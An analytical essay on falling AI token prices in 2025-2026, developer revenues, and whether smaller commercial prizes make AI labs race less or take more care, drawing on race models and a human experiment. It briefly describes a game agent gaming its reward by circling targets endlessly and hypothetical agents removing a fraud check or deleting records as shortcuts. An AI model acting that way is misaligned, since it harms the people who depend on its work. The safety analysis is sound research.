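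Later data are less favourable to OpenAI. Its share of Vercel's tokens rose to 12.8 percent in July, but 85 percent of the growth was in GPT-5-Nano, its cheapest GPT-5 model, where there was least money to earn. The average price of an OpenAI token fell 42 percent in a month. These figures exclude ChatGPT subscriptions, which matter a great deal to OpenAI, but Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026) that growth across the company had stopped speeding up.

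### What the premium pays for

Most buyers stayed with closed models in 2025, although open-weight models with the same test scores cost about 90 percent less. In Demirer and colleagues' weekly data, open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December.

Nagle and Yue calculated what staying with closed models cost buyers. They looked for cases where customers used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks. For example, a customer might pay $3 for a closed model that scores 80 when an open one that scores 82 costs 50 cents. If all these customers had switched, the average price on OpenRouter would have fallen by more than 70 percent. Nagle and Yue extended this to the whole market and estimated savings of $24.8 billion for 2025, with alternative estimates from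 $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

It is better to read the $24.8 billion as an estimate of how much buyers paid for everything the benchmarks left out, including their own inertia. Buyers lost that money only if they cared about nothing but benchmark scores and price. Nagle and Yue think other things must have mattered too, and suggest switching costs, trust in a brand, lack of information and reluctance to use foreign models, but they could not separate these reasons.

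Open models had been cheap all along, so low prices can't explain why their share of tokens suddenly rose in 2026. OpenRouter attributes the rise to open models becoming good enough to work as agents, which only a few developers' models could do well at the start of the year. If so, part of the premium that buyers paid in 2025 was for real ability that the tests hadn't measured. Companies also began to watch their AI bills more closely in 2026, which probably contributed to the rise.

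Some of the premium pays for the software around the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on the agent tests that Cloutier and colleagues ran, but it wasn't better to use. They attribute this to Claude Code, the program that lets Claude read files, run commands and check its own work. OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, was still crude by comparison. A rival that matches Anthropic's model on a benchmark therefore hasn't yet matched its product, and a developer with a slightly better model may earn nothing extra from it if its agent software is worse.

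Reliability also differs widely between the companies that run open-weight models. In 14 percent of observations in Demirer and colleagues' data, the delay before the first token was more than five times as long as with the fastest company selling the same model. A business that runs a customer service line may pay more for one accountable supplier with guaranteed uptime.

whoisnnamdi, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a blog essay, adds support contracts, privacy, rules on keeping customers' data and the risk to a buyer's reputation. A hospital that wants to use an AI model with patient records, for instance, may rule out any supplier that stores them, however well its model scores.

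The essay also argues that brand matters more than intelligence, because a model's maker explains more of the variation in prices than its benchmark score does. In Demirer and colleagues' regressions, the score alone explains 10 percent of the variation. Adding the maker to a longer list of characteristics raises the explained share from 46 to 59 percent. But a maker's identity reflects more than brand, including its agent software, its reliability and any ability that the benchmarks miss, so a high price for Claude could be due to a good reputation or a good model.

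Being first can matter as well. OpenRouter's 2025 study, which the essay quotes, describes a "glass slipper" effect, in which customers with an unsolved problem try each new model until one works, then build their systems around it and stay. This gives a developer a reason to reach a new level of ability first, even if rivals match it a few months later. But the rapid turnover of 2026 suggests that many customers don't stay long.

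### Revenue, profit and company value

Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). That is consistent with Cloutier and colleagues, who had put its annual rate at more than $65 billion in August. Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Those rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17 billion in the year's first three quarters, so Anthropic added about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

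We would expect slower growth if close rivals were starting to limit what Anthropic could charge. But no company can keep more than doubling its revenue every quarter, and we can't tell from a single quarter whether growth slowed because of competition or just because the company had become large. The price cuts came in late September, too late to explain much of the slowdown.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, about 3 cents per dollar of revenue, after making a profit in the previous quarter. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing. A company that rents computers at short notice probably has more demand than it planned for, so the loss doesn't show that customers had stopped paying for Anthropic's models. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a kind of debt that lenders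 can turn into shares.

A company can also report an operating loss when its product is profitable, because the cost of training the next model counts against the revenue from the current ones. Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing that quarter covers both training and serving. If more than about 6 percent of that went to training, Anthropic would have made an operating profit without that expense. But it can't stop training, because customers would leave once rivals had better models. In terms of the earlier pricing example, Anthropic may earn a good margin on each task but use up the money on continually working to keep its lead.

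Investors expect Anthropic to earn much more than it does now. At the close of its first day of trading, November 19, 2026, its share price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). That is 26 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. The shares fell below their offer price within a week but were about 45 percent above it by December 4, which would make the company worth about $2.2 trillion. To earn 5 percent a year on that value, Anthropic would need an annual profit of $110 billion, well above its current revenue of $68 billion a year.

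These investors don't seem to believe that the rewards have flattened. They may be wrong, and a price that moves by hundreds of billions of dollars within weeks shows how unsure they are. Kharazian, the Ramp economist, told Nolan that optimists expect better models to sell for ever higher prices because they are worth more to customers, but that "normal technology" doesn't reach the market that way. A high valuation still gives a developer a way to pay for training before it makes a profit.

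### Who keeps the money when prices fall?

Nvidia has profited far more from AI than any model developer. Its revenue in the quarter it reported in November 2026 was $115.8 billion, 93 percent of it from data centers, and its net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). It kept 56 cents of every dollar of sales as profit. Cheaper tokens hadn't hurt it, because developers and cloud companies were still buying chips faster than before.

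Nvidia's quarterly revenue was almost seven times Anthropic's, but much of that money comes from investment in future capacity rather than from what people pay for AI today. If model developers never earn enough to cover their commitments, demand for chips will eventually fall, and so will Nvidia's profits.

Cloud companies compete hard when they sell open-weight models. OpenRouter alone lists 131 companies that run models, up from 78 a year earlier. Cloud companies face less price competition when they resell closed models. Demirer and colleagues found that different clouds charge almost the same price for the same closed model, probably because their contracts with the developer require it.

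The cloud companies' larger advantage is that they own the computers. Rents for AI chips rose in 2026 while token prices fell, which moved money from companies that rent computers to companies that own them. Anthropic's filing lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, supplies chips and computers for training Claude, and resells the models, and it can gain from all three. But a cloud company that builds data centers for Anthropic also shares the risk that Anthropic won't be able to pay for them.

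Marketplaces take a percentage of spending, so they earn less per token when tokens are cheaper. Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 percent after March as customers moved to Chinese open models. Its total revenue still grew because customers bought so many more tokens.

Users have gained the most from falling prices. When a closer rival forced the leader in the earlier example to cut its price from $3 to $1.50, the leader's customers saved the entire $1.5 million a month that it lost. On OpenRouter, the average price per token fell by 84 percent between January and November 2026. Multiplying that fall by the number of tokens would overstate what users saved, because they would never have bought 52 times as many tokens at January's price. Nagle and Yue cite a survey-based estimate that people get $97 billion of value from chatbots beyond what they pay, which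 is more than Anthropic earns in a year.

### Which tasks still reward the best model?

Most work doesn't need a frontier model. Demirer and colleagues gave each token the intelligence score of the model that processed it. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but 90 percent of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less. The average score varied by task, from 0.51 for programming and 0.47 for science to 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation.

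The table below adds what buyers paid. The first three rows use Vercel's figures for July 2026, and the translation row uses Demirer and colleagues' OpenRouter data for November and early December 2025. The last column is a judgment based on both sources.

| Kind of work | What buyers did | Reward for the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | DeepSeek ran nearly a third of tokens, but Anthropic took over 80% of spending | Steep for hard jobs |
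| Back-office agents | Their share of spending was about 2.5 times their share of tokens | Probably steep |
| Personal assistants | Google's share of tokens fell by more than half in a month, while DeepSeek's more than tripled | Mostly flat |
| Translation | Buyers used the weakest models and paid about $0.17 per million input tokens | Flat |

In programming, the reward for having the best model depends on the task. An agent can rename variables with a cheap model, but a wrong answer when looking for a fault in a payment system may waste hours of an engineer's time. Vercel concludes that buyers first decide what level of model a task requires and then choose by price within that level. It adds that the fierce price competition is "in the part of the market with the least money in it."

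A model can do nearly all the work in a category and still earn its developer little. Translation was the most concentrated category in Demirer and colleagues' data, with a concentration index close to 8,000, yet it was among the cheapest. Prices don't simply rise with the stakes of the work, either. OpenRouter users paid $1.40 per million input tokens for help with search rankings but only $0.16 for legal work. Those users were mostly app developers, so a law firm might well pay more.

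The tasks that reward having the best model also change as cheaper models improve. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 are the first open-weight models to do a significant share of the agent work that used to go to closed models. Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for more than 90 percent of the growth in open models' share of Vercel's spending in July, with new models priced at more than 11 times DeepSeek's average per token. Buyers were therefore willing to pay for quality even among open models. In the same month, the four largest frontier developers' combined share of spending fell to 89 percent, after seven months at or above 93 percent.

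## Does a smaller commercial prize make developers slow down or take more care?

Models of AI races mostly predict that developers take more care when winning matters less to them. In most of these models, a developer's care depends on how much better it is to win than to lose, compared with how much the developer would lose in a disaster. But a price war can cut every developer's profit without making winning matter less.

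### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the basic model, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

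Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity", but in a commercial race we can read it as the prize, which is how much better off a team is if it wins than if a rival does. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose *n* teams choose their safety without knowing anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and a win is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

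*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The prize is multiplied by the number of teams, so halving the prize reduces the danger as much as halving the number of teams.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With five teams and *μ* = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

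| Prize *e* | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 58% | 45% |

A smaller prize makes the race safer in every column, but it helps much less when teams know how capable they are. When they know everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the prize (Δ/*e*). With a lead of 0.2 and a prize of 1, its safety is 0.2. Halving the prize raises that to 0.4, but if the second team also closes half the gap, safety falls back to 0.2. Close substitutes are likely to shrink both the leading AI developer's prize and its lead.

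### When every profit falls together

The table changes the prize and nothing else. A price war can also change what success is worth, so it helps to write the prize as a ratio:

*e* = (value of winning − value of losing) ÷ (value of winning − value of a disaster)

Suppose the winner earns $100 billion, a loser earns nothing, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Then *e* is 1. If a price war cuts the winner's earnings to $20 billion and losers still earn nothing, *e* is still 1. The winner gains less, but it also has less to lose in a disaster, so it takes the same risks as before. For *e* to fall to 0.25, losers would have to earn $15 billion when the winner earns $20 billion.

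Low profits do the most good when developers already fear a disaster for reasons other than profit. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the basic model gives every firm a payoff of zero in a disaster. If the people running a developer would give up another $80 billion to prevent one, the same price war lowers *e* from 0.56 to 0.2, even though losers still earn nothing.

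### How much of the racing comes from the prize?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) tries to estimate how much a smaller commercial prize would change developers' speed and care. In its model, three labs divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and research on stronger models. They race from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A slower lab has more time to learn about safety, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it.

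Gan calculates how much danger a month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. In equilibrium this hurdle is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate. *κ* measures how much each month of head start improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, the hurdle comes to about 8.3 percent a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points. Another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and the remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize. A rule that set the same pace for all three labs would accept a month of delay for a reduction of just 0.25 percent.

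| Case | Computing used for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize a third as large | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the second row, only the prize shrinks and labs slow down a great deal, which supports the hopeful argument. The result is the same if the prize stays large but a head start becomes half as decisive, which might happen if customers can easily switch to a later model. Adding labs speeds up the race, but not enough to cancel this effect. If a fourth lab joined and the prize fell to a third of its size, the hurdle would be 5.5 percent, well below 8.3 percent. But as in the older model, cutting the prize and the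 rest of each lab's value by the same proportion changes nothing.

These numbers illustrate the theory but don't measure any real lab. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing into research and set *κ* to produce that result, so the contest's 7.5 points are what the other two forces left unexplained. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that chance is 25 percent, the hurdle drops to 1.7 percent, and the contest's share of the extra risk from racing falls from 65 percent to 44 percent, averaged over the order in which the two forces are removed. The model also leaves out revenue from customers, so we have to guess how far falling token prices would shrink the prize.

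Gan finds that if every lab published its research findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Today's open-weight models are far from this ideal, since they trail the leaders by months and the leading labs keep most of their methods private.

### When can rivals hold back together?

Gan's labs choose one research share and keep it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate *β*. If the danger is a constant hazard *λ* whenever the leader is ahead of safety, there are three possibilities:

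- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain a safe pace together.
- If *λ* is between that level and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, a firm does better to slow down at least briefly, even against a rival that always races.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so a hazard of 0.9 allows either outcome. If profits rise less steeply with capability and *α* falls to 1.5, the upper cutoff drops to 0.75, which is below the hazard, and endless racing is no longer worthwhile. Flatter returns therefore help, but a price war that halves profits at every level of capability changes neither cutoff, because *α* measures percentage growth in profit.

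A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), reaches a similar result for firms that cannot restart once they stop. A firm continues as long as the percentage increase in its profit from further progress exceeds the hazard of disaster. If profit is growing by 20 percent a year and the annual hazard is 10 percent, the firm continues whether it earns $1 billion or $10 billion.

In the middle range, both firms would be better off if they both held back, but neither gains by doing so first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that a large enough advantage for the winner keeps everyone racing however bad the shared catastrophe would be. Restraint is more likely in Fudenberg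 and Koh's model because firms can see a rival slow down and do the same.

The number of firms matters as well as the size of the prize. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though success has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer from any catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

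A price war that drives out half the developers could therefore make the race safer, though the survivors would have more to win. In this model, extra resources for each firm reduce the danger when there are few firms and increase it when there are many. If only a few developers survive, a long price war could leave each with too little to spend on safety.

### Accidents that customers notice

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that competition can raise spending on safety. In its example, travel agencies all use the same AI model in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money and its reputation suffers, so each agency can pay for extra safety training. An agency that prevents such mistakes lowers its costs and takes business from the others.

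Some of that gain comes at the other agencies' expense, so each agency spends more on safety than would maximize the group's combined profit. The formulas imply that, with five firms whose products are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), a small cut in one firm's accident costs is worth 3.7 times as much to that firm as to the industry as a whole.

More competition can also lead firms to spend less on safety, because it reduces profits and firms that sell less have fewer accidents to prevent. With two firms, the amount each chooses to spend falls as their products become more alike, until similarity reaches about two thirds on the same scale, and then rises. Adding more downstream firms lowers what each one spends. The company that supplies the model may also spend too little, because it can't charge its customers for the full benefit they get from safety training.

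These results differ from those of the race models partly because the paper covers everyday mistakes and excludes catastrophes. A customer who gets bad advice can blame the travel agency and book with another, so safety helps win sales. If a catastrophe ruined every developer, the careful ones couldn't profit from their care.

The race models and the travel agencies also differ in what firms give up for safety. In the race models, precautions slow a developer down, which matters less when the prize is smaller. The travel agencies pay for data and training, which cost the same when profits fall. AI developers face both the delay and the expense, so a price war could make them more willing to delay a dangerous model but less willing to pay for better training of an ordinary one.

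### Can developers with thin margins afford restraint?

Opponents of the hopeful argument think low profits leave developers unable to afford restraint. The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write for governments, compares AI developers with airlines. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents, especially among the smaller carriers. AI developers face fewer detailed safety rules than airlines do, so low profits could affect AI safety more.

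Protecting its reputation gives a developer a reason to take care, but that reason weakens as its expected profits fall. Suppose a developer could save $10 million by skipping a round of tests, at the cost of a 5 percent chance of an accident that drives away all its customers. If its future profits are worth $400 million, the expected loss is $20 million, so it runs the tests. If a price war reduces those profits to $100 million, the expected loss is only $5 million, so skipping the tests is more profitable.

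Legal liability doesn't shrink along with profits. If the same accident would also bring $300 million in damages, the expected damages add $15 million, which gives the developer reason to test again. But a developer worth only $100 million would go bankrupt before paying the full amount, so liability protects the public less well when companies are short of money.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* also considers liability for the company that supplies the model. New liability gives everyone more reason to prevent accidents but leaves them with less profit to spend on prevention, so safety spending can go up or down. Shifting existing liability from the travel agencies to the supplier changes only the supplier's fees.

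The thin-margin argument doesn't yet fit the largest developers well. Despite its recent operating loss, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. It could afford months of testing if its shareholders were willing to wait. The argument probably applies better to a smaller company that has no rich investors and sells access to a model much like everyone else's.

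### An experiment with human players

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 participants online and paired them to race as companies developing a new technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps.

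Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more in each round. A player who chose it earned 2.4 units if the other player chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. A player who chose Safe earned 1 unit if the other player also chose Safe and 0.6 if the other chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending it. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize.

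A player who won or tied could lose all their earnings, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 90 percent rather than 60 percent, though they had predicted safer play at the higher risk. They had also expected players' general attitudes to risk, which they measured beforehand, to predict who would choose Unsafe, but found no evidence for this.

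They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their opponents. Among players who were level and had just played Safe themselves, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80 to 90 percent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The paper's title comes from a second pattern, that being behind was associated with more Unsafe choices, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe rose by about a third with each step behind in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048), but the effect was smaller and not statistically significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

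The experiment doesn't show whether a smaller prize would have made people more careful, because the prize was 100 units in every group. Players also risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Each played about nine rounds online, with no shareholders, regulators or safety staff to answer to. The copying is still worrying for the hopeful argument, because if developers behave in the same way, one that cuts corners could lead others to follow, even if there is little money at stake.

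### Prizes that token prices leave out

In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Sam Altman explains why a developer might keep investing while prices fall. He writes that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He also describes a model's intelligence as roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up in intelligence needs several times as many resources as the last. But he claims that the value of each step to society grows even faster than the resources required.

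Suppose one step costs $1 billion and is worth $2 billion, the next costs $10 billion and is worth $40 billion, and the third costs $100 billion and is worth $2 trillion. The value per dollar spent rises from $2 to $4 to $20, which is an extreme case of convex returns. A rival one step behind would miss nearly all the value, even if it were only a few months late.

But Altman's claim is about value to society, and a developer doesn't necessarily keep that value. If two developers reach the third step together, competition passes most of the $2 trillion on to users. Altman also had to persuade investors to pay for the next step. Buyers' behaviour supports the claim only for some kinds of work, such as hard programming jobs.

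A developer can also benefit from a model without selling it, by using it to build the next one. METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

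If only one developer had that advantage, each year of work would add 12 months to its lead, measured at the old pace. A price war over tokens would barely reduce this reward. However, METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so its estimate doesn't show that Anthropic was increasing its lead. Rivals with good models may also have sped up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge the estimate.

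Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes an exception for AI that improves itself too fast for anyone to catch the leader. METR's finding makes that exception more plausible than it was when AI gave researchers little help. But doubling the speed of research isn't enough on its own. To stay ahead permanently, the leader would need each new model to speed up work on the next by more than followers gain from copying.

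A developer can gain this advantage while its best model is still secret, which makes restraint harder to agree on. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that breaks an agreement to hold back can race unseen until it releases the result. If it goes undetected for six months and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, it is three months of full-speed work ahead when its rival finds out. When the danger is moderate, the agreement can't be sustained if detection takes too long. Inspectors inside the labs could detect violations sooner, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR as an example.

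Governments have other reasons to want the best model. A company choosing a customer service agent can ignore Kimi K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws, but an intelligence agency or an army can't. It won't accept the second-best model just because its tokens are cheap. Both papers by Fudenberg and Koh mention that their theoretical models may apply to competition between the United States and China.

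### Calling for a slower pace while releasing new models

The heads of several leading labs have said they favor slower development. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei agreed this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed it. By then more than 1,300 people had signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on the tools needed for a slowdown.

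OpenAI released a new flagship that same month, and OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices and launched other models. On September 29 six companies, including these two, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits. Gan points out that the accord does not limit speed. In Gan's model, labs that had to put 25 percent of their computing into safety, up from 5 percent, would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if labs put the same share into safety and kept to a common pace.

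The labs asked for a rule that would bind everyone, which suggests that each still expected to lose something important by slowing down first. If cheap rivals had already removed the reward for racing, a lab could have slowed down alone and lost little. The labs' apparent expectation of a loss fits the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A lab might also doubt that slowing down alone would do much good. When one of Gan's three labs almost stops its research, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent.

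Developers may also call for a slowdown out of self-interest. They give up nothing until someone enforces it, and critics warn that government rules could protect the big developers from new competitors. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support industry-wide rules simply to relieve the pressure to keep up, rather than out of public spirit.

September was also too early to judge whether the labs meant it, because they had almost certainly trained that month's models before Amodei's essay appeared. The price cuts are even weaker evidence, because a lab can charge less for an existing model without building a stronger one. Lower prices can even slow research for a while, since heavier customer use leaves fewer chips for researchers, though the extra revenue may later pay for more chips.

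Amodei's proposals are better evidence of which prize the labs care about. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) opposes a general pause but suggests that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would delay the model's contribution to AI development, a reward that falling token prices leave almost unchanged.

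## Do cheaper models make buyers and developers more willing to accept bounded agents?

A price cut makes it cheaper to let an agent keep working after its result is good enough. For many jobs, that makes an agent that stops early less attractive, although buyers can have other reasons to want one. Cheap tokens have less influence on how developers train agents, and training also affects whether an agent stops.

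### Capability and ambition

How much an agent can do is separate from how much it tries to get. A frontier model told to repair one failing test and then stop is very capable but has a small goal. An early game-playing agent was far less capable but had an open-ended goal. In a boat race that also awarded points for hitting targets, it kept circling and hitting the same few targets and never finished. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that this agent had no concept of a reward model. It still collected points without limit, in a way its designers hadn't intended.

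When being best pays less, a developer has less reason to spend a billion dollars on a stronger model, but this doesn't affect what the model will aim at. A company that has given up on the frontier can still build a weaker model into an agent that never stops, and the leader can sell the strongest model with tight limits. The last step of the hopeful argument, from weaker incentives to bounded agents, therefore works only if buyers start preferring bounded agents or developers start training agents differently.

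### What each kind of limit gives up

The simplest bounded agent stops once it reaches a set threshold and gives up any further improvement. The online shop loses little from this if its customers don't notice the difference between 1.9 seconds and 1.5, but more if the owner has set the threshold badly, for instance at two seconds when customers start leaving after one.

An agent with a spending cap can't finish jobs that would exceed it. Suppose 70 of 100 repairs take less than $1 of tokens, 20 take between $1 and $3, and 10 take more. With a $3 cap, the agent leaves the last ten unfinished. If token prices fall tenfold, $3 pays for work that used to cost $30, so the agent can search ten times as long under the same cap. Lower prices don't loosen caps on tokens, running time or permitted actions in this way.

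Caps on effort also do little to prevent harmful shortcuts. An agent can remove the shop's fraud check in one step using almost no tokens, while a proper repair might take 50 steps. A tight cap could even make the shortcut more likely.

Jessica Taylor, whose analysis of open models and racing came up earlier, designed the quantilizer to deal with this kind of problem. The abstract quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximizer that has to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a list of ordinary actions and how likely a trusted person would be to take each one. It ranks them by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks from those at random, in proportion to the original likelihoods. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was, so

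expected harm ≤ expected harm of ordinary behaviour ÷ *q*.

Suppose an ordinary programmer would remove the fraud check once in 100,000 repairs, and that each removal loses $100,000. The average loss is $1 per repair. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of these repairs would remove the check at most once in 10,000 repairs, for an average loss of no more than $10. A maximizer would remove it every time if that gave the fastest page. If load times after ordinary repairs are spread evenly between 1.5 and 5.5 seconds, the quantilizer's repairs average 1.7 seconds and the maximizer's 1.5, so the owner gives up an average of 0.2 seconds by using the quantilizer.

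The guarantee weakens on long tasks. An agent that picks from the top tenth separately at each of three steps can make a harmful sequence 1,000 times (10 × 10 × 10) as likely as before. An agent that works for days takes thousands of steps, so it would have to choose among whole plans to keep the original guarantee.

Cheap tokens don't make quantilizers more competitive. One way to build a quantilizer is to generate 100 candidate repairs and pick one at random from the best ten. Picking the single best repair costs the same because it uses the same 100 candidates, so the quantilizer gives up the same amount of performance at any token price.

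### A $10 job before and after a price cut

A bounded agent that stops early saves tokens, and how much this matters depends on the token price. In the example below, the job is worth $10 to the buyer if the agent succeeds and nothing if it fails. The success rates and costs are made up.

| | Bounded agent | Agent that keeps searching |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 95% |
| Token cost | $1.20 | $2.00 |
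| Buyer's average gain | $7.80 | $7.50 |
| Token cost after a tenfold price cut | $0.12 | $0.20 |
| Buyer's average gain after the cut | $8.88 | $9.30 |

The extra searching raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points, which is worth 50 cents. At the old price, the searching costs 80 cents, so the buyer does better with the bounded agent. At the new price, it costs 8 cents, so the searching agent is the better choice. A price cut of 37.5 percent would have made the two equal.

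The price cut also makes the extra search worthwhile for any job worth more than $1.60, whereas before the job had to be worth more than $16.

So far the only drawback of searching longer has been the token bill. But an agent that keeps looking for a better result may also try things the buyer would never have allowed, such as deleting records. The buyer should choose the searching agent only when

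gain in success rate × value of the job > extra token cost + extra expected harm.

After the price cut this becomes $0.50 > $0.08 + *h*, so the bounded agent is again the better choice when the expected harm *h* is more than 42 cents a job. An accident that costs $420 and happens once in 1,000 jobs is enough to cancel the searching agent's advantage. Further price cuts could raise this limit only to 50 cents, which is how much more the searching agent is worth when tokens are free. Any expected harm above that favours the bounded agent at every token price.

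But the buyer may not pay for all of the harm. Suppose the harm averages 60 cents a job and half of it falls on other people. The buyer counts only 30 cents, so he chooses the searching agent, which leaves him $9.00 against $8.88 from the bounded one. Once everyone's losses are included, that choice is worth only $8.70. At the old token price, the same buyer would have chosen the bounded agent to save money, and other people would have avoided the harm even if no one had considered it.

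### When buyers want an agent to stop

Randall Hunt, the chief technology officer of the consulting company Caylent, told Nolan that businesses were tightening their AI budgets and examining the return more closely. Claude Opus 5 came with a setting that lets users trade capability against cost. The article suggests that the leading companies may mainly be competing for everyday business customers, who don't necessarily need the most powerful model.

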